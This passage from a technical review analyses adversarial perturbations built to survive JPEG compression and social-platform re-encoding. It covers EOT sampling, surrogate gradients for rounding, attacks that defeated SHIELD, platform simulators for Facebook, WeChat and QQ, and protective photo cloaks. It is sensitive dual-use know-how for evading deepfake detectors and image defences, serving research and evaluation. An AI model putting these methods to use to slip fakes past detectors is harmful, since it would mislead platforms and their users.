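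The attacker's choice of probabilities matters as well as the choice of transformations. If the attacker in the two-frequency example assumes a 10% chance of removal, the averaged gradient is (1, 2.7), and a perturbation in that direction needs a length of 2.88 to survive removal. If the attacker assumes 90%, the gradient is (1, 0.3) and the length falls to 1.04. Overstating how often the hardest case occurs can therefore produce a smaller robust perturbation than using the true frequency. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) applies a related idea to photographs that people want to protect from face swapping. It replaces EOT's uniform probabilities with ones that a separate model chooses for each photograph, and trains that model to make the perturbations as robust as possible against a target set of transformations.

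### Sampling and noisy gradients

Each draw requires its own pass through the transformation and the detector, so a step with 40 draws takes roughly 40 times as much computation as an ordinary PGD step. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views of each 3D object and saved time by reusing up to 80% of them in the next step.

With fewer draws, the gradient is noisier. In the two-frequency example, a single draw gives either (1, 3) or (1, 0), while the true average is (1, 1.5). With n draws, the second number has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n, which is 1.5 for one draw and about 0.47 for ten. Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. Small samples also often miss rare transformations. If a platform compresses one picture in twenty very heavily, an attack that uses five draws per step will miss that case in 77% of steps. But the errors partly cancel over many steps, so an attacker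 can also compensate for a small n by running the attack for longer.

Sampling more transformations cannot correct a badly chosen distribution. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) analyses random resizing in attacks that transfer between models. It separates the error into random scatter, which shrinks in proportion to the number of gradients averaged, and distortion from the average transformation itself, which averaging does not reduce.

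The number of draws needed depends on the setting. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reported no significant gain beyond ten. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reported a substantial improvement from one draw to five but only a marginal one from five to ten, and ten took much longer to run. In *DRIFT* (2025), more draws helped more at larger perturbation budgets. Going from five draws to twenty lowered the accuracy of a randomized defence by about 6 percentage points at a budget of one brightness level, and by about 19 points at budgets of four to eight levels.

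### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Noisy gradients can mislead the people who test a defence. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied a defence that applies a random series of operations to several copies of a picture and averages the network's predictions. The operations came from a pool of up to 33 kinds, including noise, blur, colour changes, cropping and JPEG. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16 levels, they found:

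| Attack | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|
| None | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, combined with EOT | 85.46% |
| Standard EOT | 70.79% |
| Their improved attack | 6.34% |

An evaluator who ran only standard EOT would have concluded that the defence worked well. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.83% under standard EOT and 29.91% under the improved attack.

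Sitawarin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the variance of the gradients. They measured how much the gradient's signs varied between draws, on a scale where random signs would score 1. Standard EOT scored 0.97, so the direction in which to change each pixel was nearly random from one draw to the next. When they used the same order of operations for all draws within a step, the variance fell only to 0.94, but accuracy under attack dropped from 70.79% to 51.44%. Fixing the order biases each estimate because it ignores every other order during that step, but the reduction in noise outweighed the bias.

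The improved attack also changed the loss. Standard EOT averages the losses computed for each copy. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the network's raw scores first and then maximized the lead of the highest-scoring wrong label over the correct one, which gave less variable gradients. They reduced the variance further by giving more weight to gradients that pass through shortcut connections. They also used momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step and so averages gradients across steps as well as across copies. Momentum without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and shortcut weighting without momentum lowered it to 51%.

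AutoAttack performed worst partly because its component attacks usually stop as soon as the model makes a mistake. One mistake is enough against a model that always gives the same answer, but a random defence may give the correct label on the next draw. Stopping early is also risky for shared files, because a perturbation that fools the detector on one simulated copy may fail on the copy that the platform makes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related problem for attacks on defences that clean pictures with an image generator. EOT steadies the gradient during the attack, but the defence draws new randomness afterwards, so the perturbation still has to work on a draw that the attacker never tried.

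Upload pipelines probably vary less than a defence that draws from dozens of operations, so their gradients should be less noisy. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports that many randomised defences have too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD. Still, a tester who finds that perturbations fail after simulated re-encoding needs to check whether the attack was too weak. A result that stops changing as draws are added does not rule this out. In experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, standard EOT with 200 steps left a defence's accuracy at 74.81% with five draws, 74.46% with ten and 76.06% with twenty, but a better attack reduced it to 6.34%.

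## Finding a gradient through JPEG's rounding step

Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs a gradient from every altered copy of the picture, but the rounding step in ordinary JPEG compression does not provide a useful one. Colour conversion, subsampling and the cosine transform only compute weighted sums, so a small change passes through them predictably, but rounding can erase it. In the earlier example with a quantization step of 10, raising a coefficient from 22 to 22.1 changes nothing, because both values decode to 20. The slope is zero there, and it is undefined at 15 and 25, where the decoded value jumps by 10.

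Software finds the gradient for a pixel by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between that pixel and the detector's loss. Every route from pixel to loss passes through a rounding operation, so every product is zero. With a gradient of zero, projected gradient descent (PGD) never changes the perturbation. In the *MetaCloak-JPEG* experiments with ordinary JPEG at qualities 50, 75 and 90, the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel.

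The zero gradient is misleading because a change of 4 would move the coefficient from 22 past the rounding boundary at 25. Attackers therefore replace it with a surrogate gradient, a slope that roughly describes how the decoded value responds to larger changes.

### Four replacements for the slope

Let z be a coefficient divided by its quantization step, so that JPEG stores round(z).

The straight-through estimator keeps the rounding but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. Researchers first used it to train neural networks that contain rounding steps. A slope of 1 is correct on average, since raising a coefficient by one quantization step raises the decoded value by the same amount.

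Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with a cubic formula:

round(z) + (z − round(z))³

The cubic approximation to rounding has slope 3 · (z − round(z))², where z is a coefficient divided by its quantization step. The slope is zero when z is a whole number and rises to 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers, where rounding switches from one to the other. Coefficients near this boundary therefore get the most weight in the gradient. The approximation's error is also largest at the boundary, where it reaches an eighth of a quantization step. If JPEG has already compressed the picture with the same steps and block grid, nearly every z is close to a whole number and the gradient almost disappears. Starting from a random perturbation should help.

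*Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) describes a network that recovers raw camera data from JPEG files, and builds its version of rounding from sine waves, as a Fourier series. Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, gives the formula with ten terms:

z − Σ (−1)^(k+1) · sin(2πkz) / (kπ), with k from 1 to 10

Adding terms brings the curve closer to true rounding but takes more computation. It also makes the curve ripple, so the slope can change sign over a very short distance.

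The remaining option is to add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to z instead of rounding it, which *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) uses as one of its baselines. The slope is then exactly 1, and in busy parts of a picture the noise is about as large as the real rounding error. But unlike rounding, noise doesn't set small coefficients to zero. With a step of 50, a coefficient of 13 could come out anywhere from −12 to 38 and would average 13, but JPEG always decodes it as 0. An attacker who relied on noise would therefore overestimate how much of a fine pattern survives.

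The table shows the slope that each method assigns to four coefficients when the quantization step is 10, calculated from the formulas above.

| Method | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 22 | Coefficient 22.5 | Coefficient 24.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-through estimator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic formula | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Fourier series, ten terms | 1 | 1 | −1 | 19.5 |
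| Added noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 22.5, an attacker using the Fourier series would conclude that raising the coefficient lowers its decoded value. Reich tested several approximations of rounding and found that the cubic formula performed best. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* found that the noise and cubic methods did not reliably help in training classifiers that contain a JPEG layer, but training a network is a different problem from perturbing a picture.

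### Real JPEG forwards, an approximation backwards

Each step of an attack has a forward pass, which compresses the picture and runs the detector to compute the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Shin and Song used their cubic formula in both passes. An attacker can also run real JPEG in the forward pass and use an approximation only in the backward pass, a method Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The straight-through estimator is the special case in which the backward pass treats the operation it approximates as if it returned its input unchanged.

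Suppose a coefficient starts at 22, the quantization step is 10, and each iteration of the attack raises the coefficient by 2. An attacker who ignores JPEG might stop at 24 because the detector already gives the wrong answer, but compression would then round the coefficient to 20. With real JPEG in the forward pass, the detector still receives 20 when the coefficient is 24, so the attack continues and raises the coefficient to 26, which decodes to 30.

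An attack that uses an approximate forward pass can appear to make progress when it is making none. If the quantization step is 50 and the coefficient is 24, the cubic formula returns about 5.5, but real JPEG returns 0. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using an approximation in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Neither defence was JPEG, however, and Shin and Song's results show the cubic formula is close enough to work in both passes.

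The straight-through estimator has a different limitation, which is that its gradient ignores the size of the quantization step. The encoder divides each coefficient by the step and the decoder multiplies by it again, so when rounding is given a slope of 1, the step cancels out. The cosine transform and the colour conversion also cancel with their inverses. Apart from the effects of subsampling and the limits on pixel values, the gradient is the same as if there were no compression. A coefficient with a step of 5 therefore gets the same weight as one with a step of 50, even if the perturbation budget is too small to change the second one's rounded value. The attacker can learn which changes survive only from the forward pass, where the detector receives the compressed picture.

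Reich similarly points out that adding JPEG's actual distortion to a picture as if it were fixed noise is equivalent to applying the straight-through estimator to all of JPEG, so the resulting slopes do not depend on JPEG. His own variant uses true rounding in the forward pass and the cubic slope in the backward pass, and he reports that this works better than a constant slope of 1. BPDA generally needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong.

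### Matching a real encoder

An attacker has to approximate other parts of JPEG besides coefficient rounding. Encoders also round the quantization steps to whole numbers and keep them between 1 and 255, and decoders limit pixel values to between 0 and 255. The slope is zero beyond these limits, because raising a value already at its maximum changes nothing. Reich replaced them with soft limits that leave a small slope outside the range.

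Leaving out the limits makes little difference at moderate quality but a large one under extreme compression. At quality 1, Shin and Song's version multiplies ITU's example table by 50, which raises the first luminance entry to 800, although a real encoder would cap it at 255. Reich measured how closely simulated images matched the output of OpenCV, a widely used image library, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for closer matches. In his example at quality 50, Shin and Song's version reached 43.13 dB and his own reached 43.25 dB. At quality 1, they reached 18.05 dB and 36.39 dB.

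Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) published this method in *Differentiable JPEG* and used it to compute strong adversarial attacks. They report an average improvement of 3.47 dB over the best recent alternative across all quality settings, or less than half the squared error. Under strong compression, the improvement reached 9.51 dB. The difference probably matters less for shared photographs, since most of the reposted JPEGs that Guillaro and colleagues collected were compressed far less strongly.

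The same quality number may also produce different amounts of compression in a simulation and in ordinary software. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) describes an image-forensics system trained through a simulated sharing step, which halves each picture's width and height and then compresses it. Its simulated quality 50 corresponded to about quality 80 in the standard codec, as measured by PSNR. A perturbation that survives such a simulation at quality 50 may have undergone only mild compression, so testers need to repeat the test with a real encoder.

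*Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* argues that researchers have not evaluated differentiable versions of JPEG thoroughly enough, and have not extended them to attacks that search for the least perceptible perturbation. It proposes such an attack, which adapts the compression while it runs. It reports that this attack succeeds more often than earlier robust attacks for the same amount of perturbation.

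### How attackers defeated JPEG as a defence

The early case for JPEG as a defence relied on attackers not planning for it. Shin and Song tested attacks that do plan for it, using the ResNet-50 classifier and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed perturbations with their cubic formula and evaluated them with an ordinary JPEG encoder. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under a ten-step attack with a budget of three brightness levels.

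| Perturbation computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| No JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Quality 50 only | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four conditions | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

Preparing for quality 50 made the perturbation almost perfect at that setting but no better than an ordinary attack at quality 25. To cover all four conditions, Shin and Song combined their gradients and gave more weight to the conditions in which the attack was doing worse. With L the loss in each condition, the weight for condition i was

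1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ)

The combined perturbations were more robust than the ordinary ones, though their L2 norm was only about 8% larger and the limit per pixel was the same.

Making the classifier choose one particular wrong label was harder. With a budget of seven levels, the ordinary attack succeeded on 99.2% of the uncompressed pictures. At JPEG quality 25, it succeeded on only 0.1%, while the combined attack succeeded on 69.1%. That 69.1% is more important than the 691-fold increase Shin and Song report, which means little because the ordinary attack's 0.1% was a single picture out of 1,000.

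Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that the same weakness affected many defences. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that leave attackers without a useful gradient, and they distinguish three causes. Operations such as rounding shatter the gradient, random transformations make it noisy, and very long chains of computation can make it vanish or explode. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though harmful perturbations still exist.

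A tester can look for signs of this failure. A one-step attack may outperform an iterative one, or an attacker without access to the model may do better than one with full access. The attack should also succeed more often as the perturbation budget grows, and always succeed when the budget is unlimited. If either doesn't happen, the attack is probably too weak to show anything about the defence.

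Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed, without a formal proof, to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially. One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with ones and zeros showing which thresholds it exceeds, which discards small differences much as rounding does. Its designers' own attack left accuracy at 50%, while BPDA reduced it to 0% with the same budget of about eight levels.

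Guo and colleagues' work was also among the nine. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past its JPEG defence by using real compression in the forward pass and treating JPEG as the identity function in the backward pass. They don't report a separate accuracy for JPEG, but accuracy with the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences dropped from over 60% to 0%.

### The SHIELD evaluation

Das and colleagues developed a more elaborate compression defence, SHIELD (2018). It compresses a picture at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, then builds a new picture from patches chosen at random from the four versions. Four classifiers, each retrained on JPEGs at a different one of these qualities, vote on the new picture's label. Das and colleagues reported that attacks reduced accuracy by 16.3% with the defence and 57.19% without it, but their simulated attacker knew only the classifiers' architecture.

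Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, tested attackers who knew more. They adapted PGD to each part of the defence:

- Shin and Song's differentiable version replaced real JPEG.
- The attack averaged the classifiers' raw scores, because a majority vote also has no useful gradient.
- It compressed the whole picture at each of the four qualities and averaged over them, which avoided having to predict the random patches.

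Each step averaged 16 sets of scores, one for each combination of four classifiers and four JPEG qualities. The researchers perturbed 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16 levels and 20 iterations, and targeted the label that the classifiers scored lowest.

| What the attacker knows | SHIELD's accuracy | Pictures given the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| The architecture only, so the attack ignores JPEG | 38.1% | 0% |
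| The architecture and JPEG settings, but not the trained models | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

An attacker with access to only one of SHIELD's four models reduced accuracy to 20.3%. Without access to any, the attacker trained four substitutes with the same architecture and JPEG settings and reached almost the same result. Attacks made with these substitutes never produced the chosen label, but that limitation would not protect a deepfake detector with only two labels, because any error on a fake would label it real, as the attacker wants.

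The four models were similar because Das and colleagues had retrained them from the same starting network. Cornelius and colleagues trained a more diverse set from scratch, which reduced how often an attacker with full knowledge could produce the chosen label from 64.3% to 48.9%. The models still made almost as many mistakes, with an accuracy of only 2.2%.

Cornelius found that SHIELD's evaluation code also cropped each picture to its centre, which the original attacks had not taken into account. Further experiments showed that this cropping contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness. The 2019 evaluation left out the cropping to test the compression itself, and an informed attacker could still find perturbations that survived.

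### MetaCloak-JPEG and protected portraits

People can use the same methods to protect their own photographs. DreamBooth fine-tunes an image generator to learn a particular person's appearance from four to eight photographs. The perturbation in *MetaCloak-JPEG* is meant to make this training fail even after a social platform has compressed the photographs.

The method builds on an earlier protective perturbation called MetaCloak, which used EOT with blurring, flipping and cropping but did not pass gradients through JPEG. The new method runs 200 iterations on a copy of the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each iteration briefly trains the copy on the perturbed photographs, to imitate someone misusing them. It then averages the gradient over four random transformations, updates the perturbation to maximize the denoising loss, and restores the copy's original weights. The denoising loss measures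 how badly the generator reconstructs a picture after random noise is added.

Most of the transformations include JPEG, alone or combined with blurring, flipping or cropping. Their stated share is about 70%, although the listed probabilities add up to 85%. The attack starts at JPEG quality 95 and gradually widens the range to 50–95 over the first half of the run, because strong compression makes the early gradients noisy. No colour value may change by more than 8/255. The protected pictures had a PSNR of 32.7 dB relative to the originals.

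The experiments compared the method with unprotected pictures and with PhotoGuard, an older perturbation that disrupts the generator's image encoder. PhotoGuard had the same budget and a PSNR of 32.3 dB. A higher denoising loss is supposed to mean better protection:

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
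| 75 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had the highest average loss at all nine quality settings tested, but this is weak evidence of protection. The test used only four face images, and each average came from eight random draws. The standard deviations for MetaCloak-JPEG were between 0.13 and 0.18, larger than most of its leads over PhotoGuard. Even for unprotected pictures, the loss varied from 0.12 to 0.24 with no clear relation to quality. The comparison also favours MetaCloak-JPEG because it directly maximizes the denoising loss, while PhotoGuard optimizes a different objective. Another reason for caution is that the published results table still has an instruction below it to fill in the exact numbers.

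*MetaCloak-JPEG* also reports a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3%, but this is not the share of photographs that remain protected. It combines how well the perturbation keeps its direction and its size through compression:

survival = √( cosine similarity × min( 1, size after / size before ) )

A perturbation can score well on this measure and still fail to stop DreamBooth. The experiments did not include a completed DreamBooth fine-tuning run on the protected photographs, so nobody has yet shown that the higher denoising loss makes DreamBooth's portraits unusable. The paper acknowledges this and lists a larger test with 50 people and a comparison with the original MetaCloak as future work.

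Its claims to novelty are inaccurate as stated. The paper describes itself as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to make adversarial perturbations robust to JPEG by passing gradients through a differentiable version of the format, but Shin and Song did this in 2017, and Cornelius and colleagues used Shin and Song's code in 2019. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) also describes a differentiable JPEG layer for perturbations meant to survive social platforms.

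*MetaCloak-JPEG* also makes the narrower claim that using the straight-through estimator for adversarial perturbations through JPEG is novel, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already done this in 2018. They applied the estimator to all of JPEG, while *MetaCloak-JPEG* applies it only to the rounding step. Apart from the effect of any limits on pixel values, the two approaches give the same gradient, because the JPEG layer in *MetaCloak-JPEG* has no chroma subsampling and all its other operations cancel with their inverses in the backward pass.

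Combining this gradient with MetaCloak's training loop and a gradually widening range of JPEG qualities may be new. The experiments do not show how much the straight-through estimator contributes, because they include no version of the method without it.

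## Simulating what a social platform does to an image

Compression is the last of several steps a platform applies to an uploaded picture. In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe four operations on Facebook. The platform first decodes the file and limits the pixel values to between 0 and 255. It then shrinks the picture if its resolution exceeds 2,048 pixels, applies an enhancement filter, and compresses the result as a JPEG, with a quality factor that depends on the picture.

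*Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), a paper on detecting compressed deepfakes, describes the same four stages for social platforms in general. It links the quality factor to transmission speed, so the same picture might not always receive the same compression.

The enhancement filter is the hardest of these operations to identify because it adapts to each picture. It could strengthen or weaken a perturbation. For example, a filter might sharpen the picture by adding to each pixel half the difference between that pixel and the average of its four nearest neighbours. This would double a checkerboard perturbation of +2 and −2 to +4 and −4 before compression. A filter that smooths out noise would shrink the same pattern.

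### What uploads and downloads reveal

A JPEG file contains its quantization steps because a decoder needs them, so anyone who downloads a shared picture can read the steps and work out the quality factor. Resizing shows in the picture's dimensions, but filtering leaves no such record, so researchers have to compare the downloaded pixels with the ones they uploaded. *Robust Privacy-Preserving Image Sharing over Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2018) investigated Facebook's processing to design a secure way of sharing private photographs there.

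Dell'Anna and colleagues have published more recent measurements. They uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to each of three platforms and found clear differences:

| Platform | JPEG quality | Resizing rule | Average PSNR | Size of a 1,024 × 1,024 picture after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 61–92, depending on the picture | Shrinks pictures wider than 720 pixels | 36.2 dB | 720 × 720 |
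| X | 87 | Shrinks pictures wider than 1,200 pixels | 39.3 dB | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Telegram | 85 | Shrinks pictures taller than 800 pixels | 37.1 dB | 800 × 800 |

The last column follows from the resizing rules. X also left pictures of 768 × 768 pixels or smaller unchanged. Many image classifiers take inputs of about 224 × 224 pixels, so a researcher who uploaded pictures of that size to X would have found that every perturbation survived, although perturbations in a large portrait might not have survived.

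The 720-pixel limit for Facebook is much lower than the 2,048 pixels that Liu and colleagues cite from earlier research. Facebook may have changed its rules in the meantime, or it may treat files differently when they are uploaded through its API, which Dell'Anna and colleagues used.

To measure the quality factor, Liu and colleagues took 3,000 ImageNet images, shrank them to 256 × 256 pixels, perturbed them with four standard attacks and uploaded them as PNG files. They used perturbed images in case the perturbation affected the quality factor. Facebook compressed most of them at quality 92. Nobody outside the company knew how it chose the setting, so they used the most common value for every image. They did the same for two Chinese services, QQ and WeChat, where the values were 85 and 58.

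These numbers represent very different amounts of compression. Under the usual software convention, the luminance steps in ITU's example table range from 2 to 19 at quality 92, from 3 to 36 at quality 85 and from 8 to 102 at quality 58. Dell'Anna and colleagues later found that 92 was the top of the range on Facebook, so a simulator fixed at 92 would probably now underestimate the compression of many pictures.

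### A network for the unknown operations

A platform simulator is a differentiable model that reproduces what a platform does to an image. The one that Liu and colleagues built has two parts, a neural network for the operations they could not identify and a JPEG layer for the compression:

simulated copy = J( x + U(x), q )

- x is the uploaded picture.
- U is a U-Net, a network that condenses a picture in several stages to pick up broad patterns, then expands it again while reusing the detail from each stage.
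- J is a differentiable version of JPEG, with Shin and Song's cubic formula in place of rounding.
- q is the fixed quality factor for the platform.

Because the formula adds U's output to the original picture, the network only has to learn the changes the platform makes. Liu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 pairs of uploaded and downloaded pictures, adjusting U to make the simulated copies as close as possible to the downloaded ones. Results were clearly worse with 1,000 pairs and hardly better with 5,000. An attacker can place the trained simulator in front of a classifier and compute the gradient through both.

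The simulator does not cover resizing, because its output has the same dimensions as its input. The training pictures were probably also 256 × 256 pixels, too small for Facebook to shrink. Someone preparing a large portrait would have to simulate the resizing separately.

ComModel, an earlier simulator from 2020, treats the platform as an unknown compressor. It is a simpler convolutional network with no JPEG layer, so it must learn the effects of 8 × 8 blocks and rounding from examples. For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues retrained it on their own pairs. They also tested Shin and Song's JPEG approximation without a network. The table shows how closely each simulator matched Facebook's real output, and how many perturbations fooled the ResNet-50 classifier after upload to Facebook. All the attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of one brightness level.

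| Simulator used in the attack | PSNR against Facebook's output | Success after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | – | 43.5% |
| U-Net that redraws the picture | 34.2 dB | 56.0% |
| U-Net that learns only the changes | 37.4 dB | 60.5% |
| ComModel | 39.4 dB | 60.0% |
| JPEG approximation only | 39.1 dB | 81.5% |
| U-Net and JPEG layer together | 40.6 dB | 88.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that better simulation generally produces more robust perturbations, but ComModel is an exception. It matched Facebook's output slightly better than the JPEG approximation did, as measured by PSNR, yet far fewer of the perturbations made with it survived. PSNR measures the average difference between pixels, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that a simulator erases the same patterns as the platform, which is what an attacker needs. ComModel may preserve fine patterns that real rounding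 removes, in which case the attack uses part of its perturbation budget on patterns that won't survive.

Even the full simulator was far from exact. In one set of perturbed pictures that still fooled ResNet-50 after sharing, the mean squared difference between the uploaded picture and Facebook's copy was 22.5. The difference between the simulated copy and Facebook's copy was 11.3, so the simulator removed only about half of the error that comes from ignoring the platform.

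WeChat was harder to simulate. The simulator's average PSNR was 33.1 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 32, but its reported average error was 206. The two averages can only differ this much if the simulator did very badly on some pictures. ComModel's results show a similar gap, so WeChat may have treated a few pictures in a way that neither network could reproduce.

### Success before and after sharing

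A perturbation made only for the compressed copy may fail on the original file. When Liu and colleagues prepared PGD perturbations with the JPEG approximation alone, only 68.5% fooled the VGG-19 classifier before upload to Facebook, compared with 98% for ordinary PGD. This would be a problem for an evader if the platform scanned incoming files as well as its stored copies.

Liu and colleagues therefore combined both conditions in one objective. With δ for the perturbation, L for the classifier's loss and G for the simulator, the attack looks for the perturbation that will

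maximize over δ: λ · L( x + δ ) + (1 − λ) · L( G(x + δ) )

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the objective is that of an ordinary attack that ignores the platform, and lower values give more weight to the shared copy. The objective works like expectation over transformation with two transformations, one that leaves the image unchanged and one that imitates the platform. There is nothing to sample, so each step needs only two passes through the classifier.

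With this objective, 99% of the perturbations fooled VGG-19 before the upload to Facebook and 93% did afterwards. Against ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 86.5% before the upload to 88.5% afterwards, because the attack gave more weight to the simulated copy.

Liu and colleagues also adapted an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a small perturbation instead of using a fixed budget. The ordinary version fooled VGG-19 every time before sharing, but only 12% of the time after Facebook processed the pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest that this version leaves pictures just past the classifier's decision boundary. The version with the joint objective, using perturbations of about the same average size, also succeeded every time before sharing, and 70% of the time afterwards.

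### Results on Facebook, WeChat and QQ

The next table gives the share of PGD perturbations that still fooled VGG-19 after a real upload and download.

| | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 1 level | 3 levels | 2 levels |
| Number of test pictures | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Ordinary PGD | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| PGD with ComModel | 64.5% | 39% | 26% |
| PGD with the JPEG approximation only | 89.5% | 58% | 26% |
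| PGD with the full simulator and joint objective | 93% | 64% | 60% |

The improvement over ordinary PGD is too large to be chance, even on QQ, where the count rose from 4 pictures out of 50 to 30. However, the perturbation budgets differ, so the columns do not show which platform is hardest to attack. The 64% on WeChat required a perturbation three times as large as the one for Facebook.

Ordinary PGD is also a weak baseline, particularly on Facebook. The single-step fast gradient sign method, with the same perturbation budget and without being adapted to the platform, still fooled VGG-19 in 81.5% of cases after sharing. An attacker choosing between methods would therefore gain far less on Facebook than the rise from 45% to 93% suggests. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that single-step perturbations could survive printing and photography better than iterative ones.

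The simulator mattered more on WeChat and QQ, where the best ordinary attacks succeeded 34% and 46% of the time. When Liu and colleagues added their simulator and joint objective to a momentum version of the iterative attack, success rose to 80% on WeChat and 70% on QQ.

It is less clear how much of this came from the U-Net. On Facebook, the full method beat the JPEG approximation by only 3.5 percentage points, or seven pictures. On WeChat, the momentum attack did better with the JPEG approximation alone (86%) than with the full method (80%). The full method also adds both the U-Net and the joint objective. Liu and colleagues did not test the JPEG approximation with the joint objective, which would have separated their effects.

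The success rates in the table also include any mistakes that re-encoding would cause without a perturbation. This matters most for the low figures, such as the 20% for ordinary PGD on WeChat.

All of these experiments used classifiers for ImageNet or for the small CIFAR-10 pictures, gave the attacker full access to the classifier, and did not test deepfake detectors. An attack on an ImageNet classifier, which has 1,000 labels, counts as successful if a picture of one dog breed receives the label of another, whereas an attack on a detector, which has only two labels, must make it label a fake as real. The results show that a perturbation can survive these platforms, but the percentages may not apply to detectors.

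### Sharing on another platform, or twice

An attacker doesn't always know which platform an image will be shared on. Liu and colleagues prepared perturbations for Facebook with a budget of one level, then uploaded the perturbed images to Facebook, WeChat and QQ. Each table cell shows success against VGG-19 after sharing, first for the ordinary attack and then for the one prepared for Facebook. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so its perturbations match only in average size.

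| Attack | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45% → 93% | 19.5% → 25% | 21% → 26% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 77.5% → 94.5% | 26% → 36.5% | 26.5% → 41% |
| Single-step attack | 81.5% → 90.5% | 31% → 43% | 36% → 46.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 12% → 70% | 16.5% → 37.5% | 12% → 46.5% |

For PGD, nearly all of the benefit disappeared on the other two platforms. Compression there was stronger, and Shin and Song had likewise found that perturbations made for quality 50 gained nothing at quality 25. Liu and colleagues emphasize that their method still transferred better than ComModel. It did for all four attacks, but with PGD its success rate was 25% or 26%, only about five percentage points above ordinary PGD. They did not try the obvious remedy of averaging over simulators of several platforms.

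The QQ results also show how uncertain the small tests are. Ordinary PGD succeeded 21% of the time with a one-level budget in this experiment, but only 8% with a two-level budget in the earlier one. A larger budget should not make an attack weaker, so the difference probably comes from the choice of pictures or chance.

Reposting can remove a perturbation that survived the first upload. After sharing on Facebook, 88.5% of the prepared PGD perturbations still fooled ResNet-50. When Liu and colleagues compressed the downloaded pictures again at quality 75, the success rate fell to 39.5%. Random resizing and padding had a similar effect, reducing it to 41.5%. After the extra compression, the prepared perturbations were still about twice as successful as ordinary ones, whose success rate fell from 43.5% to 19.5%. However, they had been prepared for only one round of processing, and a widely shared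 picture may go through many.

### A simulator trained to erase the perturbation

Researchers have built similar simulators to protect people's photographs. *DF-RAP* (Qu, Xi and colleagues, 2024) used one, again a U-Net followed by JPEG compression, to create a protective perturbation against deepfakes. *Three-in-One* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) started from that trained U-Net and changed how the simulator works.

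Lv and colleagues wanted to stop face-retrieval systems from using one photograph of a person to find other photographs of the same person. The systems they attacked turn each face into a 64-bit code and rank stored photographs by how few bits differ. Their perturbation is universal, meaning the same pattern works on many photographs, and it changes each colour value by at most 16 levels.

Lv and colleagues call their simulator a compression generator. It cuts each picture into overlapping tiles, processes each tile separately and rejoins them by averaging the overlaps, then processes the whole picture. They compare this to JPEG, which they describe as a series of local and then global operations. The comparison is loose, because JPEG rounds each 8 × 8 block separately and has no later lossy step for the whole picture.

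The training alternates between two steps. In the first, Lv and colleagues update the perturbation so that both the perturbed photographs and their simulated copies get codes far from those of the person's other pictures. In the second, they retrain the generator to undo the perturbation by making its output as similar as possible to the unperturbed photographs in pixels, in the features that the retrieval network extracts and in the final codes. They retrain the generator only when the perturbation has reached a new best result.

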